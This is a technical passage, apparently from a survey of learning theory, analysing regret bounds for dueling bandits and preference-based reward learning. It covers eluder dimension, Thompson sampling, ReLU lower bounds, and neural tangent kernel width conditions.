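Russo and Van Roy have 4β instead of β because they compare any two members of the set, whereas here one of the two is always the fitted function.

For a class of 1,000 functions with D = 10, κ = 9.5 and δ = 0.05, β is about 1,790, so at most about 71,500 pairs can have an error above 0.5. This bound is large, but it does not grow with T and holds whichever prompts arrive.

The last step adds up the errors. Sort them from largest to smallest. The count above implies that the k-th largest error, for k above D, is at most √(βD/(k − D)), and these terms sum to at most 2√(DβT). If all rewards lie between −B and B, each of the first D errors is at most 4B. Multiplying by three and substituting β gives a total two-arm regret of at most

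6κ·√(2·D·log(M/δ)·T) + 12BD,

apart from rounding terms that stay small. Here D and M refer to a very fine accuracy, which Russo and Van Roy set at 1/T². Apart from constants, the bound is κ times the square root of the eluder dimension, the log covering number and T multiplied together.

In the example with 1,000 functions and B = 1, the bound allows an average regret of 8 per round after 10,000 comparisons, twice the largest regret possible. After a million comparisons, it allows 0.8. The number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given average regret grows in proportion to κ², D and the log covering number.

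### What the bound gives for linear rewards

When rewards are linear in d features, the gaps between them are too. Both D and log M are then about d, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound becomes κ·√(d·d·T) = κ·d·√T. This is also MaxInP's rate, so at this level of detail the bound for general classes is no weaker in the linear case.

It also matches the known lower bound. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) proves this bound for arms that fill the whole unit ball in each round. Once T is large enough, for every algorithm there is a reward function for which half the two-arm regret is at least about d√T/34.

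D measures reward gaps rather than preference probabilities, which keeps κ out of D, so κ enters only through β. For a linear function passed through a link function, Russo and Van Roy's bound on the eluder dimension contains an extra factor r², where r is the link function's largest slope divided by its smallest. For the sigmoid, r is κ/4 when a gap of zero is possible, so r² is about 6 with gaps up to 2 and about 200 with gaps up to 4.

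For other classes, D may be far larger than the log covering number, as it is when only one arm is good and the learner doesn't know which. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, D is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron. Some researchers have tried to reduce the dependence on D. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) proves eluder bounds for contextual dueling bandits and suggests using the disagreement coefficient, which is typically smaller, when contexts arrive at random. Zhang and colleagues use a localized eluder dimension.

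### Sampling a reward function instead of searching

Choosing arm b requires a search over every reward function in the confidence set. Russo and Van Roy concede that such searches can be exceptionally difficult, and for a neural network the set has no simple description. *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, avoids the search. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. In each round, it draws a function from the posterior and plays the best arm under that function.

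Thompson sampling needs no confidence set, but Russo and Van Roy use one to analyze it. Given the data so far, the sampled function and the true function have the same distribution, so any optimistic estimate has the same expected value at the arm played as at the best arm. They conclude that it has essentially the same regret bound as a search over the confidence set. This guarantee is Bayesian, meaning it averages over true functions drawn from the learner's prior.

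Ordinary Thompson sampling can explore too little when the true function is fixed. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which it is suboptimal and, for bandits with numerical rewards, proposes giving extra posterior weight to functions that predict high rewards on the contexts seen so far.

Li and colleagues adapt this to comparisons in an algorithm called FGTS.CDB. Each round, it draws two reward functions independently and shows the favorite arm of each. The weight of a reward function r in the first draw depends on

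- how well r predicts the rater's earlier choices under the BTL model,
- how large a lead r promises over the second arm shown, summed over earlier rounds and multiplied by a small number of order 1/√T.

The second draw uses the same rule with the arms exchanged. Both terms involve only reward gaps.

The promised lead also makes the proof work. Let r_1 be the first function drawn, a_1 its favorite arm and a_2 the other arm shown. Then

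regret of a_1 = (error of r_1 about the gap between a_1 and a_2) − (overestimate by r_1 of the best possible lead over a_2).

The identity is exact because the predicted lead over a_2 under r_1 appears in both terms and cancels. The second term is large for optimistic functions, so their errors add less to the regret. This term contains r_1 and a_2 but not a_1, and the algorithm draws r_1 and a_2 independently, so the proof can treat the overestimate as if a_2 came from an unrelated experiment.

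The error term is harder to bound because r_1 helped choose the pair on which its error counts. Li and colleagues control it with a *decoupling coefficient*, which takes the place of the eluder dimension. In one equivalent form, it is the smallest number dc such that

(average error on the pair chosen)² ≤ dc × (average squared error on an independently drawn pair).

If dc is small, a function that is wrong about the arm it rates highest tends to be wrong about other pairs too, so the error will show up in the data. For d linear features, dc is at most d.

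For a general reward class, half the two-arm regret is then at most about

10·e^B·√(T·dc·log(1/m)),

where m is the prior probability close to the true function. The theorem requires a true reward function inside the class, rewards between −B and B, and rewards that change smoothly with the parameters. For N functions with equal prior weight, log(1/m) is log N, and for linear rewards it is about d, which gives d√T again. The factor e^B is slightly less than √κ for the sigmoid, so it is smaller than the κ in the least-squares derivation, though still exponential in the size of the rewards.

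The decoupling coefficient has an advantage over the eluder dimension when each prompt offers few responses. It compares functions on one prompt at a time, whereas the eluder dimension counts surprises across all prompts and so can be very large for a function class with separate exceptions for every topic. Li and colleagues bound the decoupling coefficient by the number of response pairs, K(K − 1)/2, which is 120 for sixteen responses. Their linear argument seems to allow a smaller bound of K − 1, or 15, because the gaps among K responses are linear in K − 1 reward differences.

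Even when the decoupling coefficient is small, the regret bound can be large for a large network because it also contains log(1/m). With a spread-out prior, this term grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The theorem is therefore useful for a network with billions of parameters only if the prior already favors reward functions close to the true one.

Li and colleagues tested FGTS.CDB only on linear rewards, with 5, 10 or 15 features, 32 arms and 2,500 rounds. It had much less regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and a rule that scores both arms at once, even though they tuned each of those methods over four settings. It also did well without the extra weight for optimistic functions. They suspect that drawing two functions at random already gives enough exploration, but they have no proof. They drew the functions by taking gradient steps with added noise, which approximates sampling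 from the posterior that the theorem assumes.

### Answers that take several steps

A language model writes a response one token at a time, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can treat each token as a separate action. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) studies a general version of this setting, in which the learner runs two policies for H actions each and a rater compares the total rewards of the two sequences.

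Their function class contains candidate *value functions*, which give the total reward still obtainable after a given action. The value at one step should equal the immediate reward plus the best expected value at the next step. The *Bellman operator* computes this sum from a candidate for the next step, and the Bellman error is the difference between the candidate value at the current step and the sum. The *Bellman eluder dimension* is the eluder dimension of these errors, with probability distributions over situations and actions as the queries.

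The algorithm samples one value function from the posterior in each round and follows the policy that is best under it. For the second policy, it reuses the one from the previous round. Each sampled policy therefore plays at most twice, and the two-arm regret is at most twice the regret of the sampled policies alone. The regret bound is of order

H·κ·√(d_BE·T·log(bracketing number)),

where d_BE is the Bellman eluder dimension and the bracketing number is a close relative of the covering number. The guarantee is again Bayesian.

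This bound has the same form as the bound for a single choice, but κ can grow exponentially with the sequence length H. Feng and Fu state that κ is 2 for the sigmoid, but it must be at least 4 because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. If each step has a reward between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two sequences can differ by H, and κ is then about e^H, or about 22,000 for ten steps.

The theorem also assumes *completeness*, which the single-step bounds do not require. Completeness means that applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class for one step gives a function in the class for the step before. Realizability becomes easier to satisfy as a class grows, but completeness may not, since each added function must also meet this condition. When H is 1, there is no later step, and completeness reduces to realizability.

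Posterior sampling makes the requirement stricter. The true function is random in this analysis, so Feng and Fu enlarge the class until it contains every posterior that could arise, and they require completeness of the enlarged class. The Bellman eluder dimension stays at about the number of features for linear functions, because averages of linear functions are linear. With a finite class, however, the regret bound can grow linearly with T. T comparisons have 2^T possible outcomes, each of which may lead to a different posterior, so the log covering number can be as large as T·log 2, which puts T² inside the square root in the bound. Feng and Fu suggest rounding the functions to a fixed precision to limit this growth, and they leave open which other classes remain manageable after the enlargement.

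## How large the eluder dimension of a neural network is

The regret bound for a general reward class is useful only if the eluder dimension D is far smaller than the number of comparisons. D is about d for linear rewards, but it can be exponential in d for neural networks, even those with only one unit. Li, Kamath and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* for the *rectified linear unit (ReLU)*, a common building block of neural networks that outputs max(z, 0) for an input z.

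In their class, a response is a vector x of d features with length at most 1, and its reward is max(θ·x + b, 0). The weights θ and the offset b together have length at most R. For any accuracy ε below R/4, Li, Kamath and colleagues show that

D ≥ (R/(4ε))^(d/2).

### Many directions on a sphere

Let R = 1 and ε = 0.01. For each direction u, a vector of length 1, one member of the class is the function

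f_u(x) = ½·max(u·x − 0.98, 0).

The reward function for a direction u is 0.01 at x = u, falls to 0 at 11.5 degrees from u, and stays 0 on the rest of the sphere. If two directions are at least 11.5 degrees apart, each has reward 0 under the other's function.

Suppose the learner has queried a thousand such directions and found a reward of 0 every time. These queries don't determine the reward at the next direction u, because f_u and the zero function agree on all of them but differ by 0.01 at u. The eluder dimension is therefore at least the number of directions that fit on the sphere 11.5 degrees apart.

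On a circle, 31 directions fit. On an ordinary sphere, at least 100 fit, because each blocks only 1% of the surface for the others. The blocked share shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. For d = 20, the formula gives 25^10, or about 9.5 × 10^13. For linear functions with the same d and ε, and weights and features of length at most 1, Russo and Van Roy's upper bound is about 1,100.

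The proof counts directions as if the sphere had d dimensions instead of d − 1, which can overstate the count when ε is tiny. It doesn't overstate the count here, because dividing the sphere's surface area by the area that one direction blocks gives at least 2 × 10^14 directions for d = 20, more than the formula gives.

| Features d | Accuracy ε | One ReLU, lower bound on D | Linear function, upper bound on D |
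|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 3,125 | 279 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 9.8 million | 556 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 1,111 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 9,537 | 674 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 10^199 | about 34,000 |

A coarser accuracy helps a lot with 20 features, but not with 1,000.

### Why the flat part matters

A ReLU is a linear function passed through a fixed curve, like the functions that Russo and Van Roy's upper bound covers. But its smallest slope is 0, so the squared slope ratio in their bound is infinite. Li, Kamath and colleagues show that a flat curve can make the eluder dimension extremely large, so the problem is not just an artifact of the proof. This flatness is in the reward function and is separate from κ, which measures how flat the link function is.

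They express the contrast through the *σ-rank* of a class. For any fixed curve σ, this is the smallest number of features that lets every function in the class be written as σ(weights · features). For single ReLUs with 20 inputs, it is at most 21, with one feature for each input and one for the offset. So a class with a σ-rank of at most 21 can have an eluder dimension of almost 10^14.

Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently found the same obstacle. They state a lower bound of order ε^(−(d−1)), whose exponent is roughly twice the one above. Both bounds are exponential in d, but the count of directions above supports only the smaller exponent, because a cap on which the reward rises by ε is about √ε wide, not ε.

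Their result also covers two-layer networks with leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope α for negative inputs. A single leaky ReLU is never flat, so Russo and Van Roy's bound applies to it, although α = 0.01 multiplies that bound by a factor of 10,000. A second layer removes this protection. If ℓ is a leaky ReLU, then

max(z, 0) = (ℓ(z) + α·ℓ(−z)) / (1 − α²),

so two leaky units can combine into one ordinary ReLU. A larger class never has a smaller eluder dimension, so any network that can represent these single units inherits the lower bound.

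### The same problem with comparisons

So far each query has been a single response rather than a pair. If one response has the same reward under every function in the class, comparing a second response with it gives as much information about the reward function as a noisy observation of the second response's reward. In the ReLU example, the zero vector has reward 0 under every f_u, so pairing each direction with it turns the sequence of single queries into an equally long sequence of comparisons.

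The sequence is only slightly shorter without a reference response. With N directions, we can compare the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. Each comparison includes a direction that no earlier comparison did, so the earlier results don't determine its outcome. This gives N − 1 independent comparisons.

Comparisons also make the search slower. Even when the learner compares the right direction with the zero vector, a reward gap of 0.01 raises the preference probability only from 0.5 to 0.5025. The shift equals one standard error only after about 40,000 comparisons of that pair.

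### When the bound stops saying anything

If rewards lie between −B and B, two-arm regret is at most 4BT. The regret bound for general classes contains the term 12BD, which is larger than 4BT when D exceeds T/3. The bound is then *vacuous*, meaning that it permits every possible outcome. With the 200,000 prompts of Asghari and colleagues, a D of 10^14 is far above T/3. At the accuracy of 1/T² that the bound requires, D is larger still, over 10^95 for 20 features.

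Learning may still be possible when the upper bound is vacuous. In one example, one of a million answers has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. Twenty more answers have rewards of 0 or 0.5 that encode the number of the good answer in binary. The eluder dimension is still at least 999,999, because a sequence may query the million answers before the twenty. But a learner can compare each of the twenty with an answer whose reward it knows. With 600 comparisons for each, or 12,000 in total, it reads all twenty digits correctly, and so identifies the good answer, with probability at least 97%.

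The optimistic rule from the previous section would never show the twenty answers, because none of them can be the best. So in this example, the eluder bound and the optimistic rule both do badly on a problem that another learner solves quickly.

### Hidden peaks that no learner can find

Dong and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find the best action for a single ReLU, even if each query returns the exact reward.

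This is because a learner searching for a randomly drawn direction u sees only zeros until a query lands within 11.5 degrees of u, and the zeros don't indicate where to look next. With 20 features, each query has less than a 1 in 2 × 10^14 chance of landing that close, so a million queries will almost certainly fail, however the learner chooses them. Comparisons don't help, because the result of comparing any two points outside that range is a fair coin flip.

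In this example the learner loses little by failing, since the best reward is 0.01 and two-arm regret is at most 0.02 per round. The possible loss grows with the number of features. With 1,000 features and the reward function max(u·x − 0.5, 0), the best response has a reward of 0.5, and the probability that a query finds any reward is still below 10^−60. No better analysis or selection rule can remove this difficulty, so a polynomial guarantee has to exclude such reward functions or allow responses worse than the best one.

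### Failures of optimism and failures of the analysis

Dong and colleagues also give a case in which the true reward is linear and only the learner's class is too rich. The learner considers all two-layer networks of width d and always plays the action with the highest reward that the data still allow. Some network in the class always predicts a high peak in an untried direction. The learner tries that direction, finds no peak, and rules out only a tiny part of the class. It therefore needs exponentially many queries, whereas a learner that knew the reward was linear would need only d.

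This failure comes from optimism, not from the true reward function. Dueling bandit rules that show the arm with the largest possible lead are optimistic in the same way. With a neural reward class, such a rule could use its comparisons on responses that are good only under implausible settings of the network.

In a third kind of case, the algorithm has low regret but the eluder dimension gives a loose bound on it. Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation*, construct reward functions on a circle that are linear on the half containing the best action. On the other half, the functions are 0 except at N points, where they take the values ε or −ε in any pattern. These points make the eluder dimension at least N but hardly affect regret, because the best action lies elsewhere. According to Brukhim and colleagues, the regret of optimistic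 least squares does not depend on N, while the eluder bound for the same algorithm grows with N.

The *dissimilarity dimension* is an alternative to the eluder dimension. It measures how many reward functions can be listed so that each one's best action earns much less under every later function. In the circle example, this dimension is at most 16. For ReLU rewards, it is again exponential in the number of features, as it must be if no algorithm can find the peak.

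Bakhtiari (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, also argues that the standard measure ignores local structure, and restricts it to functions close to the optimal one. For linear functions passed through a link function, this restriction moves κ out of the leading term of the regret bound. It addresses a separate lower bound for sigmoid models, not the number of directions in which a ReLU can have a hidden peak.

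### Nonlinear classes that remain manageable

A class of reward functions can have a small eluder dimension even when writing it as an increasing curve applied to a linear function would take many features. Li, Kamath and colleagues prove this with *parity functions*, where each response has d properties, each +1 or −1, and the reward is the product of an unknown subset of them. With d = 20, the eluder dimension is at most 20, but writing the class in that form takes at least 1,023 features, whichever increasing curve is used.

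The dimension is small because parity functions are linear in arithmetic modulo 2. Once the learner knows the rewards of 20 independent combinations of properties, it can work out all the others. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore concludes that eluder-based guarantees reach well beyond linear and generalized linear models. But parity functions are an unlikely model of what people like in an answer, so they show that the gap exists but don't help find a useful bound for neural reward models.

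More directly relevant are the polynomial guarantees for two-layer ReLU networks by Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond Linear RL*. They do not use the eluder dimension. Their learner

- draws random feature vectors from a normal distribution and observes a reward for each,
- makes a rough estimate of the network's weights from averages over these data,
- improves the estimate by gradient descent, which works because the loss has a single minimum near the true weights.

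For a network with k units, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best reward is polynomial in d and k and grows like 1/ε². This result covers sequences of actions and assumes completeness, which adds no restriction when there is only a single choice. A bandit learner could explore this way first and then always choose the response that looks best. Its regret would then be about T^(2/3) instead of √T.

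The hidden peak cannot occur in the networks that Huang and colleagues analyze in their main theorems, because their units have no offset b. Each unit is therefore active on half of all directions, and random queries activate it about half the time. The theorems also require a well-conditioned weight matrix, which keeps the units from being nearly redundant, and a learner that can find an input with almost any feature vector up to a large length. This last condition rules out a constant feature, which would act as an offset. It is also a strange requirement for a language model, because the learner would have to find a prompt and a response for nearly every feature vector. Their learner observes rewards directly, and nobody seems to have worked out the same recovery procedure for comparisons.

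### Settling for a local maximum

Another way to avoid this problem is to aim for less than the best response. Dong and colleagues define *local regret*, which compares the learner with the worst approximate local maximum of the reward, a point from which small changes bring little improvement. Their algorithm, ViOlin, fits a model to predict the reward and how it changes around the current action, then moves to the action with the highest predicted reward. If the model is accurate near the current action, each step improves the true reward until the learner reaches a local maximum.

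For two-layer networks with bounded weights and smooth activations, local regret grows at most like T^(3/4)/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the tolerance for calling a point a local maximum. The bound uses *sequential Rademacher complexity*, which measures how hard it is to predict rewards on the queries that arrive. It is polynomial for these networks because the model's predictions have to be accurate only for actions the learner tries, whereas the eluder dimension also counts possible errors on actions the learner never tries.

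This advantage has limits. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) studies yes-or-no prediction on inputs that an adversary chooses. It shows that the number of mistakes can be exponential in d when inputs may lie very close to the boundaries where first-layer units switch. So even predicting the next answer can be exponentially hard for networks that switch sharply enough.

ViOlin also does not transfer easily to preference data. It estimates slopes by comparing the exact rewards of almost identical actions, but a rater's choice between two almost identical responses is nearly random. Dong and colleagues prove that with noisy rewards, the number of samples must grow with the dimension of the actions, even to find a local maximum. In the hidden-peak example, the flat region consists of local maxima with reward 0, so a learner that stays there satisfies the local guarantee but never finds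 a good response.

### Few arms, many prompts

The exponential bound also requires exponentially many possible queries. For single-response queries, the eluder dimension can't exceed the number of different responses. A problem with 16 fixed arms and no contexts therefore has an eluder dimension of at most 16, whatever network computes the rewards.

This is less helpful when every prompt is new. Sixteen responses to each of 200,000 prompts make 3.2 million different responses. Only fifteen gaps per prompt are independent, so the limit on D is about 3 million, which is still fifteen times the number of comparisons. The decoupling coefficient of FGTS.CDB avoids this problem for small K, but the prior term in its regret bound remains.

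Restricting the features could help more. If the features of all real responses lay in a two-dimensional plane, only 31 directions would fit 11.5 degrees apart, even if the network had thousands of features. The eluder dimension would also be small if a unit stayed on the sloped part of its curve, where it is linear, for every response. Both assumptions concern the responses as well as the network, and the number of parameters does not determine whether either holds.

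As of October 2026, there seems to be no published upper or lower bound on the eluder dimension of transformers. The ReLU result would give a lower bound if a transformer could represent enough of these hidden peaks and actual prompts and responses could reach them. An upper bound would have to rule this out. The same limit applies to any other complexity measure that yields polynomial regret bounds. For example, Dong and colleagues point out that the effective dimension, which replaces d in analyses of very wide networks, must also be exponential on their hard examples.

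## Treating a very wide network as a linear model

In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the output is nearly linear in the weights. The linear proof then applies with the network's gradients as features. A network has as many gradient features as weights, so the proof replaces the feature dimension d with the *effective dimension*, which counts how many directions the data occupy.

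### Gradients as fixed features

Let h(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ on an input x, which encodes a prompt and a response. Let θ_0 be the random initial weights, and let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ_0. The first-order expansion is

h(x; θ) ≈ h(x; θ_0) + g(x)·(θ − θ_0).

The right side is linear in θ, although g can be a complicated function of x.

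A toy example shows why width makes the linear approximation accurate. Take m weights that all start at 1, and let the output for one fixed input be the sum of their squares divided by 2√m. Suppose training must raise the output by 1. To first order, adding 1/√m to every weight does this, but the true increase is 1 + 1/(2√m). With 100 weights, each moves by 0.1 and the error is 0.05. With 10,000 weights, each moves by 0.01 and the error is 0.005.

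The *neural tangent kernel (NTK)*, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, measures how similar two inputs are to the network. It is g(x)·g(x′)/m, where m is now the number of units in each hidden layer. As m grows, the kernel approaches a fixed number that depends only on the two inputs and the depth of the network. For one hidden layer of ReLUs and inputs of length 1 at an angle α, it approaches

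(3(π − α)·cos α + 2·sin α)/(2π).

The kernel is 1.5 for identical inputs, 1.45 for inputs 10 degrees apart, 0.32 for inputs at a right angle and 0 for opposite inputs. The larger its value, the more a training step on one input changes the prediction for the other.

### From NeuralUCB to comparisons

In 2020 Zhou, Li and Gu used this approach for bandits with numerical rewards. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, trains a network to predict rewards and uses the network's gradients to measure uncertainty. Its regret bound is the effective dimension times √T, up to logarithmic factors. NeuralTS, a version that uses Thompson sampling, followed in 2021.

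Verma and colleagues extended both algorithms to comparisons, as NDB-UCB and NDB-TS. They needed a new confidence set, because the earlier one holds only for networks trained on squared error. In each round, NDB-UCB

- trains the network on all comparisons so far, minimizing −(1/m)·Σ log σ(predicted lead of the winner) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ_0‖²,
- shows as the first arm, x_1, the response with the highest predicted reward,
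- shows as the second arm the response x with the highest value of h(x; θ) + β·w(x, x_1).

The width w has the same formula as in the linear proof. The difference vector z is now the difference between the two arms' gradients at θ_0, divided by √m, and V starts at κλ times the identity matrix. The radius is

β = κ·√(d̃ + 2·log(1/δ)) + (kernel norm)·√(κλ) + 1,

where d̃ is the effective dimension and the *kernel norm* measures how hard the true reward is to express with the NTK.

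Suppose the network predicts rewards of 0.75 for the wordy vaccine answer, 0.5 for the clear one, 0.25 for the vague one and −0.5 for the wrong one. The wordy answer is the first arm. Adding bonuses relative to it of 0.2 for clear, 0.6 for vague and 0.9 for wrong gives scores of 0.7, 0.85 and 0.4. The wordy answer has no bonus and scores 0.75, so the vague answer becomes the second arm. NDB-TS instead draws each response's lead over the first arm at random, with the predicted lead as the mean and the bonus as the standard deviation.

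Both algorithms rely on the same error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted reward gap for every possible pair is off by at most β·w + 2e, where e is the error of the first-order expansion. The proof has three steps.

- Some weight vector θ_f gives the true reward of every response that occurs, through the linear formula g(x)·(θ_f − θ_0).
- At the trained weights, the gradient of the loss is zero. This is the same equation that defines θ̂ in the linear proof, apart from the regularization term and small errors, so the linear argument bounds the distance from θ_f.
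- Replacing the linear formula with the network's actual output adds an error of at most e for each arm.

The second step requires that training reach a point where the gradient is exactly zero. In *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Oh, Park and Paik call this infeasible in practice and take a fixed number of gradient steps instead.

From here, the proof follows the linear one. The two-arm regret of a round is at most 3β·w + 6e, and the determinant of V limits the sum of the widths. If e is at most about 1/T, half the two-arm regret is at most

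(3/2)·β·√(2c·d̃·T) + 1,

where c is the largest possible squared length of z. Apart from the kernel norm term, this grows like κ·d̃·√T, the linear rate with d̃ in place of d. NDB-TS has the same rate.

The constants are again large. With d̃ = 10, κ = 9.5, δ = 0.05, a kernel norm of 1, c = 1 and κλ just above 1, the bound on the average loss per round is 2.7 after 10,000 comparisons, although the loss cannot exceed 2. After a million comparisons, the bound is 0.27.

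### What the theorem assumes

Besides the width condition, the guarantee needs five assumptions.

- All rewards lie between −1 and 1, which keeps κ at about 9.5 for the sigmoid.
- Every input has length 1, and its second half repeats its first half. This is harmless, because we can write any normalized input twice and rescale it. Together with a symmetric initialization, it makes the network's output exactly 0 before training.
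- The matrix H of kernel values between all TK inputs has a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ_0 > 0.
- The kernel norm stays below a constant.
- The effective dimension grows more slowly than √T.

The third assumption makes realizability easy to satisfy, because a wide enough linearized network can fit any list of TK rewards exactly when H has no zero eigenvalue. The assumption also rules out having the same response to the same prompt available in two rounds, since H would then have two identical rows and its smallest eigenvalue would be 0.

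The kernel norm, √(2·hᵀH⁻¹h), where h is the list of true rewards, is larger when the rewards are harder to fit. For two responses whose inputs are 10 degrees apart, it is 1.2 if both have reward 1, but 9 if one has reward 1 and the other −1. If every reward is 1 or −1 and unrelated to the others, the kernel norm typically grows like √T, and the regret bound then grows at least like T. So the theorem allows any reward function, but its bound is useful only when similar inputs have similar rewards.

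### How fast the effective dimension grows

Verma and colleagues define the effective dimension as

d̃ = log det(I + H′/(κλ)),

where H′ is the sum of zzᵀ over every pair that the learner could have shown in any round. This is the sum of log(1 + μ/(κλ)) over the eigenvalues μ of H′. If κλ is about 1, an eigenvalue of 100 adds 4.6 to the sum, while an eigenvalue of 0.01 adds only 0.01. Billions of weights can therefore give a small d̃, provided that the gradients vary mainly in a few directions.

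The proof needs only the determinant for the pairs shown. Nobody knows these pairs in advance, so the definition includes all possible pairs, which can only increase the determinant. NeuralUCB's version uses single arms instead of pairs, and Verma and colleagues expect their own version to be larger. If a prompt has 16 responses whose gradient features, divided by √m, are orthogonal unit vectors, and κλ is 2, then one comparison adds 0.69 to the log-determinant, while including all pairs adds 33. For linear rewards, including all pairs increases the log-determinant much less, by at most log K for each of the d features.

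The third and fifth assumptions also conflict unless λ_0 shrinks over time. All pairs together span T(K − 1) directions, and in a very wide network the eigenvalue of H′ in each is at least about K·λ_0. Therefore

d̃ ≥ T·(K − 1)·log(1 + K·λ_0/(κλ)), approximately.

If λ_0 and λ are fixed, this grows like T, far above √T. Raising λ reduces d̃ but makes the kernel norm term in β grow like √λ, so the regret bound still grows at least like T for a fixed kernel norm. The bound can be useful only if λ_0 falls toward zero as comparisons accumulate.

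With a fixed number of input features, λ_0 eventually falls because the inputs crowd together. Two inputs 10 degrees apart are enough to bring it down to 0.05 for the network with one hidden layer. But when there are many features, this can take a very large number of inputs. Random inputs with 1,000 features are nearly at right angles, and by a rough calculation, the smallest eigenvalue stays near 0.1 even with millions of inputs. With 200,000 prompts, sixteen responses each and κλ = 2, d̃ would be at least about 1.8 million, compared with 447 for the square root of 200,000.

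If the encodings of real prompts and responses vary mainly along a few directions, d̃ can be far smaller than it is for random directions. Its value depends on the data and the kernel. Widening the network does not change it, because extra width only brings the gradient products closer to their fixed limits.

### Where the fourteenth power comes from

The error e of the first-order expansion depends on how far training moves the weights. At θ_0 every predicted gap is 0, so each comparison contributes log 2 to the sum in the loss. Training cannot end with a higher loss than this, and after t comparisons the weights have therefore moved by at most 2·√(t/(mλ)). A lemma from the earlier work on neural bandits then bounds e by a constant times L³·√(m·log m)·(distance moved)^(4/3), where L is the depth of the network. Verma and colleagues state the result as

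e ≤ C·L³·m^(−1/6)·√(log m)·(t/λ)^(4/3).

This error has to fall to about 1/T, because every earlier comparison contributes an error of order e to the estimate of θ_f, and the total over T comparisons has to stay bounded. Ignoring constants and logarithms,

m^(−1/6)·T^(4/3) ≤ 1/T, so m^(1/6) ≥ T^(7/3), so m ≥ T^14.

For 1,000 comparisons, the width must be about 10^42. If the network has two hidden layers, the matrix between them has about 10^84 entries. The required width is so large because the error e falls very slowly as the network gets wider. Making the network a million times as wide reduces e only by a factor of ten.

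The exponent in t^(4/3) appears to be a slip, because the distance moved grows like √t and its 4/3 power therefore grows like t^(2/3). With this correction, the same calculation gives m ≥ T^10. The theorem remains valid as stated, since it assumes more width than necessary. But for 1,000 comparisons, T^10 is still 10^30, far wider than any network anyone could build.

A separate condition requires the width m to be at least of order T⁴K⁴/λ_0⁴, so near-duplicate inputs require a much wider network. If two inputs are 10 degrees apart, the factor 1/λ_0⁴ is at least 160,000. If λ_0 shrinks like 1/√T, m must be at least of order T⁶K⁴.

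### Tests with 50 units per layer

Verma and colleagues ran experiments using networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each round offered five arms with five features each, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The true reward was either 10(x·θ)² or cos(3x·θ) for a random vector θ, and the simulated rater followed the BTL model. Over 20 runs, NDB-UCB and NDB-TS had less regret than CoLSTIM and two linear versions of the NDB algorithms, whose regret grew linearly. Regret rose with both the number of arms and the number of features, which the researchers varied from 5 to 25.

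The linear methods had almost no chance of learning these rewards, because both reward functions give x and −x the same reward and the inputs are symmetric around zero, so the best linear approximation is constant. A linear learner that received the 15 squares and products of the five features could represent the first reward function exactly. The experiments show that a small network can learn a curved reward from preferences, but not that it needs fewer comparisons than a linear method with suitable features.

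The experiments also depart from the theorem in several ways.

- The algorithm recomputes the gradient features at the current weights and retrains the network every 20 rounds. The theorem keeps the features fixed at θ_0.
- The regularization term pulls the weights toward zero instead of toward θ_0.
- The multiplier on the uncertainty bonus is 1.0. With rewards of at most 1, δ = 0.05 and λ = 1, the theorem would set it to at least 7.8.
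- The first reward function averages about 5.6, although the theorem limits rewards to 1.

The change of features matters most, because recomputing them changes what earlier comparisons contribute to V. The determinant then no longer grows by one known factor per comparison, and the potential argument fails. A network of 50 units may well do better with recomputed features, because it can learn ones that suit the reward, but low regret in these tests is not evidence for the fixed-feature approximation.

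### Exploring with the last layer only

V has one row and one column for each weight. A network with five inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has a 2,800 × 2,800 matrix, and a reward model with nine billion weights would have a matrix with about 8 × 10^19 entries. *Shallow exploration* avoids such large matrices by training the whole network but measuring uncertainty only in the features that enter the last layer. Xu and colleagues introduced it for numerical rewards in 2020.

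Oh, Park and Paik apply it to comparisons in an algorithm called NVLDB. Their network turns an input into d learned features, and its last layer weights them, so V is only d × d. NVLDB can use any of the three selection rules from the linear setting: the widest surviving pair, the best arm with its toughest competitor, or the joint score. Like VACDB, it gives more weight to comparisons with low variance. If v_t is the variance of comparison t, half the two-arm regret is at most of order

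d·√(Σ v_t) + √(dT) + T·d³·m^(−1/6)·(distance)^(4/3).

The last term includes the distance between the true rewards and the network's predictions, measured in the same way as the kernel norm. It arises because the features keep changing during training. The middle term remains even if the rater is always consistent, whereas VACDB's linear bound can fall to about d in that case.

The last term stays bounded if the distance is bounded and m is at least T^6, which is 10^18 for 1,000 comparisons. The table lists this requirement on m alongside the conditions that Oh, Park and Paik list for other algorithms.

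| Algorithm | Feedback | Gradients used for uncertainty | Width condition | Width for T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | Numerical | All weights | T^7 | 10^21 |
| Shallow exploration by Xu and colleagues | Numerical | Last layer | T^3 | 10^9 |
| NDB | Comparisons | All weights | T^14 | 10^42 |
| NVLDB | Comparisons | Last layer | T^6 | 10^18 |

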